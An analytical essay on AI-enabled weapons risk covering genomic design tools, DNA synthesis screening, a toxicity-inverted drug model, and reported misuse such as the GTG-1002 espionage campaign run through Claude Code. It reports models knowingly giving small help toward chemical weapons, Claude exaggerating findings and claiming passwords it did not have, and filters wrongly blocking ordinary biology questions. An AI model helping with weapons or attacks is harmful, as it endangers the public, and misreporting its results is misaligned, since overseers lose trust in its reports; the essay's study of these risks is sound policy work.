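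A genome in a computer file can't infect anything until someone turns it into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company, which can check the order. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of downstream defence, which guards the physical step rather than restricting the model. If such checks caught nearly every dangerous order, regulating AI developers would remove little further biological risk, and the fourth premise of the case for regulation would fail in this field.

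### What a biological design tool does

Merchant, King and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, describe the Stanford and Arc model Evo as a genomic "autocomplete". A user supplies a stretch of DNA, and Evo continues it with the letters its training suggests should come next, much as a chatbot continues text. Evo learned from 2.7 million microbial genomes instead of text and computer code, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*.

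Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, distinguishes specialised scientific AI, which does one narrow task very well, from assistants such as ChatGPT Deep Research, which help with many tasks in conversation. Evo outputs a string of letters, with no explanation of what they do or how to build them. The novices in Active Site's trial, who often ordered the wrong materials even with a chatbot's advice, would have had little use for it.

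These tools are also small. Evo has 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. General-purpose AI improves with enormous amounts of data and computing power, but in biology a fairly small model can be enough if its makers train it further on the right data, as Hindustan Times points out. A university group can therefore build a leading design tool, and Evo's makers published the model for anyone to download.

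### Sixteen working viruses

*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors can treat bacterial infections with phages, but the bacteria often evolve resistance. The researchers started from ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Its genome has only about 5,400 letters and 11 genes.

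The team further trained two versions of Evo on about 15,000 genomes from the same family of viruses and generated thousands of candidates. Software then narrowed these down, using criteria such as whether a design was likely to infect the intended bacterium. The team had nearly 300 of the designs made and tested them in the laboratory. Sixteen, or about one in 19, produced working phages.

A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, but a comparable mixture of natural relatives could not. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported the findings when they appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and the journal *Science* published them in August 2026.

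This does not show that AI can now design a human pandemic. The team chose one of the smallest and best-understood genomes in biology, and still needed a great deal of expertise. Without the extra training, Evo couldn't reproduce ΦX174. None of six standard programs could find all 11 of the virus's genes, so the researchers had to write their own. Stanford University (2026) describes designing genomes and getting them into bacteria as neither easy nor inexpensive.

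Longer genomes will be harder to design. *From prompts to genomes* explains that a sequence that a model rates as natural can still fail, because a virus's parts have to work together and with its host. CAS, which runs scientific databases, expects the number of designs researchers must build and test to grow much faster than computing costs. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data, a precaution that no law required.

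So the first premise is only partly true. The tools can design a working virus, but the evidence is limited to a tiny phage designed by experts, who had to synthesize all of the designs as DNA to find out which ones worked.

### How suppliers check orders

Synthesis screening means checking whether orders for custom DNA or RNA, or the customers who place them, pose a danger. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. The US government's official reason for screening, given in the Federal Register (2023), is that someone who wants a dangerous organism no longer has to obtain a natural sample.

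Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a piece for The Scientist, how suppliers screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order. Many suppliers do this voluntarily under a shared industry protocol, which Gammack calls useful but largely unenforced.

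He is asking the government to regulate his own industry, for a reason that fits the third premise well. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A supplier that skips it may win the order, while the public bears the risk. This externality is real even though large suppliers would also benefit from a rule that raised their cheaper rivals' costs. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry capture of the regulator among the dangers.

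In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* summarises their argument that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and that screening is among the most effective and least restrictive safeguards available. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts it as an advantage that the burden of screening falls mostly on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI developers. That could make the letter look self-serving, but leaders of American DNA companies signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

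### Proteins that the software missed

Screening by resemblance has a weakness, because a design tool may produce a protein that does the same job as a known toxin but has a rather different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft scientists, tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs. The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and some did much worse than others.

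The researchers handled the discovery much as a security team handles a zero-day, publishing only after they had worked with the software's makers on updates. They made the most sensitive data available only to approved applicants. The updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants that were most likely to work according to computer predictions.

It's hard to say how dangerous that 3% is. Nobody made any of the proteins, so some or all of the missed ones might not work, and the predictions might have ruled out some that would. The study covered single proteins, which are much simpler than the genome of a virus. An update also has no effect at suppliers that don't install it or don't screen orders at all.

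Still, the result is encouraging for screening. The flaw turned up in a test rather than an attack. Suppliers could fix it with new software, whereas a design tool that people have already downloaded can't be updated in the same way. But screening will need continued testing, because the design tools will improve too.

### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening. A 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal research money, but in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came 15 months late and takes full effect in October 2027.

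The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets out the main duties in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- To be certified, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They also have to check who their customers are, report any order that the screening flags, and store their records for eight years or more.
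- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, with a limited exception for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be shut out of federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run mock attacks on the screening programs. This is a big improvement on 2024, when suppliers largely vouched for themselves, and it gives one body the job of finding further flaws like the one Wittmann and colleagues found. However, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and the policy came without enough of it, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on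 coverage in *Science*.

The most important omission is buyers who don't take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are free to buy from suppliers that don't screen. A supplier that serves both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen them all, but one that serves only privately funded customers has little reason to. The people most worth stopping, such as terrorists, are therefore the least likely to be covered, because they are unlikely to have federal funding.

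Congress could fix this by passing a bill such as the Senate's S. 3741, which would make the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and have NIST test screening programs against AI-designed sequences.

### Why screening isn't enough by itself

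Even a law that covered every American buyer would leave three gaps. One is older benchtop machines, because the new policy applies only to newly sold ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in laboratories, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. This gap should shrink as those machines wear out.

Foreign suppliers are a bigger problem, because a customer refused in one country can try another. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%. Border checks are a poor substitute for screening, since American agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Hopkins is more hopeful about trade, suggesting that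 many suppliers may adopt the same checks everywhere, without a treaty, if they must screen orders to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for companies that want American business, but the requirement would not affect other suppliers.

The third gap is that some dangers don't involve ordering DNA. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Some laboratories already hold live pathogens, as the orthopoxvirus laboratory in Anthropic's report apparently did or hoped to. Chemical weapons such as sarin contain no DNA. A chatbot's safeguards could help in these cases, where a DNA supplier would never see an order.

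Even if DNA providers meet the 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, screening might still leave work for AI developers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the targets. More than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target refers to the companies that screen, roughly 72% of all providers would catch a dangerous order and 28% would miss it.

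In one scenario from the forecasts by Parry and colleagues, a rule on chatbots that removed a quarter of the extra outbreak risk was worth about $1 billion a year. If screening had already removed 72% of that risk, the same rule would be worth about $280 million a year. This calculation overstates the effect of screening, because it assumes that every plotter needs to order DNA and picks a supplier at random. Even so, a benefit of $280 million a year would easily justify the cost of testing models and keeping safeguards ready, though it might not justify making every chatbot refuse ordinary questions about viruses.

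### The burden on ordinary biology

Screening DNA orders burdens biologists less than restricting models does, because it doesn't affect most of their work. They can read, ask questions and design sequences freely, and only someone whose order is flagged has to explain it. Chatbot filters act much earlier, when a question about a virus could have almost any purpose. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 initially blocked so many ordinary biology questions that the company changed its filters in August 2026, cutting false blocks by about 85%.

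But screening adds work for legitimate researchers and their institutions. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the new policy but expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Universities may also add checks that the policy doesn't require, because one person's mistake can cost a whole university its funding. One of Sentinel Bio's targets is to keep genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. This is sensible because researchers who face long delays have a reason to look for a less careful supplier.

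The burden of screening is justified if false alarms stay rare and suppliers can clear regular customers quickly. Based on the published evidence, screening has a better balance of benefits and burdens than broad restrictions on what models may say about biology. Screening is still regulation, so the case for guarding the physical step is about which companies to regulate. The suppliers' complaint about competitors that skip the checks is good evidence that voluntary screening won't be enough.

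### Why rules for frontier developers miss design tools

Rules written for the largest AI companies would barely apply to Evo. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

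A common estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the units of data that a model reads. For Evo, a token is one letter of DNA. The version of Evo 2 that King and colleagues used has 7 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on roughly 2 trillion letters:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8 × 10²²

That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold and less than a thousandth of the Californian one. The extra training on 15,000 small genomes adds almost nothing.

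Lawmakers could set a lower threshold for biology, as the United States briefly did. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By this estimate, the model behind the phages would have fallen just below even that threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover many harmless academic models, and it would soon be out of date as researchers learned to do more with less computing.

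Revenue is no better as a test, because a research group can give away even a very capable model and earn nothing from it. The training data and what the model can design matter more. A rule could, for example, require a safety assessment before anyone publishes a powerful model trained on data from viruses that infect people. It would affect few researchers, and the precaution that Evo's makers took voluntarily would become normal practice.

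Frontier developers are still relevant here, though. Jedlička describes a third category, scientific AI agents, which break a large goal into smaller tasks and carry them out. If a general-purpose agent could operate a design tool and judge the results, the user would need less of the expertise that King's team had. The danger would then depend on both the agent and the design tool, so a rule on the frontier developer would reduce it. The agent wouldn't help with the physical work, so screening DNA orders would still matter.

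### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In autumn 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. The lab is meant to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, and Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research.

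Better evidence is badly needed. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. This is partly because the decisive experiment would be unethical. Steph Guerra of RAND, an American research organisation, explains that testing biology from end to end would mean having someone build a bioweapon. Researchers have to test separate steps with harmless substitutes, as Active Site did, and estimate the rest. A public laboratory could run such tests regularly, on design tools as well as chatbots.

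The lab could also help if prevention fails. Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic. These preparations would help with all three gaps in screening.

The lab's funding is a weakness because up to two thirds of the £300 million would come from companies whose models it may have to judge. But those companies have expertise and access to models that the government lacks, so excluding them would be a mistake. The lab should be free to publish its findings without their approval. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion did not fully have that freedom.

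## AI in chemistry and materials science

The best-known demonstration of AI's danger in chemistry was done entirely on a computer. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a model they normally used to search for medicines. The model generates molecules and scores them, deducting points for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity, and in under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules. These included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made, and others predicted to be more toxic than VX.

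The idea came from an arms-control conference. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that an invitation to speak there often prompts researchers to think about how others could misuse their work. The team used publicly available data, so outsiders with similar skills could presumably have done the same.

To use one of these molecules as a weapon, someone would still have to make and release it, as with a virus. Urbina's team made none of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* correctly notes that the experiment showed how easily a drug-design tool can be turned to a harmful goal, but not that the structures it proposed were toxic. A laboratory that made and tested one molecule a day would need about 110 years to get through the list.

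VX's appearance among the model's outputs suggests that the model could identify a real poison. But chemists have known about VX since the 1950s, and known agents are already deadly enough. Aum Shinrikyo struggled to release its sarin effectively in Tokyo, and a more toxic molecule wouldn't have solved that. A new agent would appeal mainly because detectors and lists of banned chemicals might miss it.

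### What has happened since 2022

Nobody seems to have published a case in which an AI-designed nerve agent was made and shown to work, and no responsible laboratory would try. The newer public evidence is mostly about general-purpose models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when operating a computer in Anthropic's tests, sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help with efforts to develop chemical weapons. The models' willingness to help is worrying, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether their help would have been useful.

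The closest real case to Urbina's experiment is one of the two toxin projects that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. According to Business Standard, a researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of peptides (short chains of amino acids) found in venom, then developed a system to optimise them. The stated goal was to produce painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the work also covered paralytic targets. In the other project, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer and kept their identities vague in progress reports that Claude helped write.

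Anthropic's restrictions on biology extend to chemistry. The Irish Times reports that Claude Fable passes most requests in both fields to an older model, Opus 4.8. This restriction is too broad for this evidence, since most chemists work on things like drugs, plastics and batteries.

### How AI looks for new materials

In materials discovery, a model predicts which arrangements of atoms would be stable, researchers choose a candidate, and a laboratory tries to make it and then uses instruments to check the result.

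Stability depends on energy. A crystal tends to break down if its atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other compounds. For a candidate, researchers therefore calculate

ΔE = E(candidate) − E(best mixture of competing compounds)

where both energies are per atom and both sides contain the same elements in the same proportions. If ΔE is zero or negative, the candidate should be stable. If the candidate has an energy of −3.00 units and the best mixture −3.05, ΔE is 0.05 and the candidate could in theory decompose. It might still last, because decomposition can be extremely slow. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, and diamonds keep perfectly well. Exact calculations take a lot of computing, so a model learns to approximate them and picks out the candidates worth calculating properly.

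In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that the company considered the most stable. At the same time, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The A-Lab's robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

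Chemists disputed both claims. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Josh Leeman and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The software had often misinterpreted the X-ray data. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new ordered crystals were probably known disordered compounds. The A-Lab did usefully show that robots can run syntheses with little supervision, but it could not reliably identify what it had made.

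Progress since then has been real but harder to measure. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties, such as a particular stiffness. They made one of the proposed materials and found that its measured property was within 20% of the target. Jedlička treats "self-driving" laboratories, which combine AI reasoning with robots, as a separate category and an important step in automating science. None of this shows that a frontier model can invent a militarily useful material.

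### Where a better material would matter

| Material | What an improvement could do | Main existing control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosives and propellants | Give more blast or range for the same weight | Military export lists, limits on buying ingredients |
| Nuclear materials | Withstand heat, corrosion and radiation | International inspections, nuclear export lists |
| Semiconductors | Allow faster chips and more powerful radar | Export controls on dual-use goods |
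| Armour | Stop the same projectile with less weight | Military and dual-use export lists |
| Sensors | Pick up fainter heat, radiation or traces of chemicals | Military and dual-use export lists |

Terrorists have little use for most of these materials. An army needs a material that factories can produce in quantity and that survives years of storage, and developing one takes money, engineers and time. The plausible danger is that a rival state gains an advantage. Regulating American or European developers would do little to prevent that if the rival has its own models, and it could slow the defenders' research. Better armour and explosives detectors also depend on materials research, so AI would not obviously help attack more than defence here.

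### The weapons work that developers have found

Most of the documented misuse involves software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six conventional-weapons cases (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen), none of which involved designing a material.

In the Yemeni case, a group used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon. Russian freelancers built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. A developer in China wrote a program for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets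 in Taiwan. China's foreign ministry told reporters that it was unaware of the report and opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

These people already had expertise and hardware. Claude saved them programming work, perhaps a lot, but Anthropic saw only part of each project and can't say how far they would have got without Claude.

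Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also reports tests of several models on simulated drones. In one test, a model wrote software to steer a drone into a vehicle and could revise it after each of 12 launches. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches, but it hit on only 20% of 540 launches across all nine settings. No model could reliably handle camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that tried to escape. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit on 1.6% of launches overall.

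The models had no internet access and no human partner, so Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound on what they can do. But the simulation was much simpler than a battlefield, and the tests didn't measure uplift. Anthropic says access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now. Independent tests would be useful because Anthropic uses the results to support a policy it already favoured, keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states.

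The evidence about terrorists is weaker. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group, based mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members. They said fighters had used ChatGPT, Claude and other models to plan attacks, fix weapons and help design bombs. Some described foreign Islamic State trainers who arrived from about 2023 with laptops and paid subscriptions.

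Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study has no forensic evidence or company records to support this. Juelich says she can't tell whether AI made the group more capable, only that former members believed it did. These members were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so their accounts concern much weaker models than today's. The insurgency is also in its 17th year, and its fighters knew how to make bombs long before they had chatbots.

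There are isolated cases elsewhere. A man arrested in New York in June 2025 for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks claimed he had used AI to help make it. GNET, which publishes research on extremism and technology, lists the case as an example but says AI's specific effect is difficult to determine in any of the cases it lists. These cases all involve help with old, widely known methods. If AI matters here, it is because it makes existing knowledge easier to use, not because of a breakthrough in materials science.

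### Existing law on chemicals and exports

The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans the kind of weapons that Urbina's experiment raised concerns about. It defines them by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if someone makes it to use as a weapon, even if the molecule is new. Member states must also make it a crime for people on their territory to produce such weapons. Inspections, however, concentrate on declared sites and listed chemicals. Members did not add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists until 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Inspectors might therefore miss a new agent even though making it as a weapon would be illegal.

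Precursor controls restrict access to the ingredients for an attack. The European Union, for example, bars the public from buying concentrated forms of several chemicals used in homemade explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Like the screening of DNA orders, these controls apply to physical materials, so they work whether the buyer learned the recipe from a chatbot or a book. Such safeguards also have to be maintained, and in July 2023 the US Congress let the main federal programme for securing high-risk chemical sites expire. Restoring such a programme would help prevent a chemical attack more directly than restricting the chemistry information a model may provide.

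Export controls cover weapons, many dual-use goods and some of the related software and technical data, though they generally exempt information that is already public. One of the Russian cases shows their value and their limits. An employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong for European goods he couldn't buy directly, and to draft enquiries that hid the final customer. In briefings to his director, he openly described this as a way around European trade controls. The law clearly applied, but Claude made it easier to break. However, Anthropic says that Claude helped him trace a grey-import chain that already existed, which suggests that Russian buyers were already getting such goods without AI. Each request looked like normal office work, so it would have been hard to catch with a filter on the model. Checks on the seller and the shipper seem more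 promising.

Weapons software is a bigger gap. The Yemeni group used a phone-type computer and a free autopilot program, and customs officers can do little to stop either. Governments and UN investigators have usually learned of such projects from recovered hardware, but an AI company may see one while the weapon is still in development. That is a decent argument for requiring developers to report serious weapons work to the authorities, with limits on how much of other customers' conversations the developers may search.

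Reporting wouldn't catch everything. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, and the Chinese air-defence developer was using Claude alongside a separate model that ran on an internal network.

### No threshold for materials science

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but mostly ignore materials science. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that they concentrate on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. California's law and the European code of practice both rely on these frameworks, and neither appears to contain a separate threshold for materials science. A new conventional explosive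 would probably fall outside the usual categories, although Anthropic has recently added filters for high-yield explosives.

Leaving materials science out of capability thresholds is reasonable for now. A threshold needs a test, and nobody has shown publicly which materials task would indicate danger or that a frontier model can do it. A threshold based on guesswork would mainly affect people who work on batteries and solar cells.

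The lack of evidence doesn't prove safety, however, because military research is secret and Stelling and colleagues' findings suggest that companies aren't looking very hard for it. A sensible first step would be for defence laboratories to test whether a model helps an experienced team make a useful material sooner, which would cost little and wouldn't restrict research.

Mythos is good evidence about software, but very weak evidence about nerve agents and even weaker evidence about armour, which is a problem for arguments that treat "sensitive fields" as a single category. A law that imposed the same restrictions in every field with some military use would become more expensive with each field it added, but would reduce risk only in the fields where models are dangerous. A better law would name the abilities that have been demonstrated and let a regulator add others when tests justify it.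 On current evidence, it would cover exploit writing but not materials discovery.

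## Tracing an attack to its author: GTG-1002 and the anthrax letters

Anthropic learned of the Yemeni rocket and the toxin projects because the people behind them used its own model. After most attacks, investigators have only the damage to work from, and they must establish who did it, how much AI contributed, and who is responsible. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. We now know whose agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, but people still disagree about what OpenAI should be held responsible for.

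### Who was behind GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 and identified them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful.

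The attackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The system split each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. After people chose the targets, Claude mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It needed a person's approval at a few points, such as before using an exploit or taking data out.

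Anthropic's report doesn't explain why the company blamed China. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentions signs that the group passed its access on to other teams. That description would fit several governments. Investigators often link intrusions by comparing custom malware, but these attackers used little of it, relying mostly on ordinary open-source tools.

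Security researchers noticed the gap at once. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so well when everyone else finds them frustrating. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the people spreading the alarm wanted regulation that would eliminate open-source models.

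Beaumont's complaint is the strongest. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities and the affected organisations, so the evidence may well exist, but nobody else could check it. Tentler's doubt is easier to answer, because Anthropic admits that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. LeCun's remark is about motive, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show the report is wrong.

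Anthropic supported its attribution better in September 2026, when it linked another group, GTG-20006, to Russian espionage. It said one operator spoke Russian, the targets centred on Ukraine and its drone suppliers, and its findings agreed with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. It also published indicators, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods two months earlier. An impostor could fake the language, and other countries spy on Ukraine too, but outsiders can test the claim.

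The 2026 report also undermines possible reasons for believing the 2025 one. Anthropic's investigators say that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because criminals and lone activists have adopted the same methods. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop mentions an exploit-producing operation run by Chinese undergraduates. Skilled work from China is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese state involvement than it once was.

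### Users behind resellers

AI companies can often read the attackers' instructions, which gives them an advantage over other investigators. But they may not be able to identify the person behind the account.

The orthopoxvirus grant application in Anthropic's September report came from an account that an anonymising reseller used to serve more than a dozen customers, according to Business Standard. One customer had Claude prepare the whole application in about an hour. Banning such an account cuts off all the customers without identifying any of them.

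In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson quotes Anthropic as saying that after the ban, users of the platform behind the chikungunya request continued to reach Claude through "ZDR partners". ZDR stands for zero data retention, meaning the AI company doesn't store customers' conversations, so there may be no record to examine later.

Stolen accounts are worse, because they point to an innocent party. ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from a victim and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a trade in anonymous access, with professional middlemen and automated sign-ups. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories that were using Claude's answers to train their own models.

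A rule that made resellers verify their customers, as certified DNA suppliers must, would help. It wouldn't stop attackers from using stolen keys, and it might push careful attackers elsewhere. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched, so the cases Anthropic publishes probably overrepresent careless attackers.

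### What genetics proved about the anthrax letters

A biological attack may leave no account to trace. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took more than eight years and over 10,000 interviews to reach a conclusion that people still dispute.

Homeland Security Newswire's *25 Years After Amerithrax* recounts the investigation. Suspicion first fell on Steven Hatfill, a biological weapons expert who later won a large settlement from the government for the false accusation. The FBI then focused on Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before any court had tested the evidence against him. The FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone.

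Genetic analysis greatly narrowed the search. Scientists quickly identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which only a limited number of laboratories held. They later found small numbers of mutants among the spores and developed tests for four of the mutations. The FBI ran these tests on more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that had the strain. Eight contained all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to a single flask in Ivins's care, RMR-1029.

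Laboratories had shared their cultures with one another, so the samples weren't independent, and this result can't be read as odds of less than one in a hundred that another source would match by chance. A US National Academies panel that reviewed the science in 2011 added that the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. It concluded that the science was consistent with the flask being the source but couldn't prove it. Even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, and other people had access to it. The FBI needed circumstantial evidence to connect the flask to Ivins, such as his late nights in the laboratory.

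*Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) lists the anthrax letters, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2007 British foot-and-mouth outbreak as cases whose origins investigators struggled to establish. Scientists matched the foot-and-mouth virus to a laboratory strain within days. They traced the strain to a site at Pirbright, where a research institute and a vaccine company both worked with it, but they never established which of the two had released it.

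### AI-designed pathogens

A 2026 report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, warns that AI could design biological agents that escape existing methods of attribution, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The anthrax inquiry shows why this is plausible. Its genetic evidence depended on comparing the spores with stored cultures, and a genome that an AI model wrote has no stored parent culture.

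However, someone would still have to make the pathogen, and DNA orders, equipment purchases and laboratory visits all leave evidence. An unfamiliar genome would deprive investigators of one kind of clue, though it was the most useful kind in 2001.

AI may also help investigators. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a model to recognise genetic engineers' habits in the DNA they had built. It identified the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 about 70% of the time. But these laboratories had openly shared their work and had no reason to disguise it. If many people used the same design tool, its patterns would show up in all their work, and investigators might identify the tool but not the user.

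The list of suspects is also likely to grow. In 2001 the FBI could at least start with the laboratories that held the Ames strain, but *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes biological capabilities that once belonged to state programmes as increasingly available to others.

Better attribution could still deter governments. In a collection of essays from NTI, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that, along with more transparency and clearer accountability, it would help prevent states from acquiring biological weapons. This makes more sense for a government that fears retaliation than for someone who expects to die in the attack. A government would also have to resist naming a culprit too early, because although Hatfill got a settlement, a country can't undo retaliation against the wrong state.

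The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for more investment in microbial forensics, the science of tracing germs to their source. This investment would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to matter little, since it would also help distinguish a laboratory accident from a natural outbreak.

### How much of the work was AI's

Anthropic says Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002. It bases this estimate on the pace and pattern of the requests, which at times arrived faster than a person could type them, but it doesn't explain what it counted. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people supplied only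 about 3–5% of the working time. But people made nearly all the important decisions, which working time doesn't measure.

None of these percentages measures uplift, which is how much AI added to what the group could already do. A spy agency with enough hackers might have got into the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. Measuring uplift would require comparing the attack with what the same group could do without AI, and a real attack doesn't provide that comparison.

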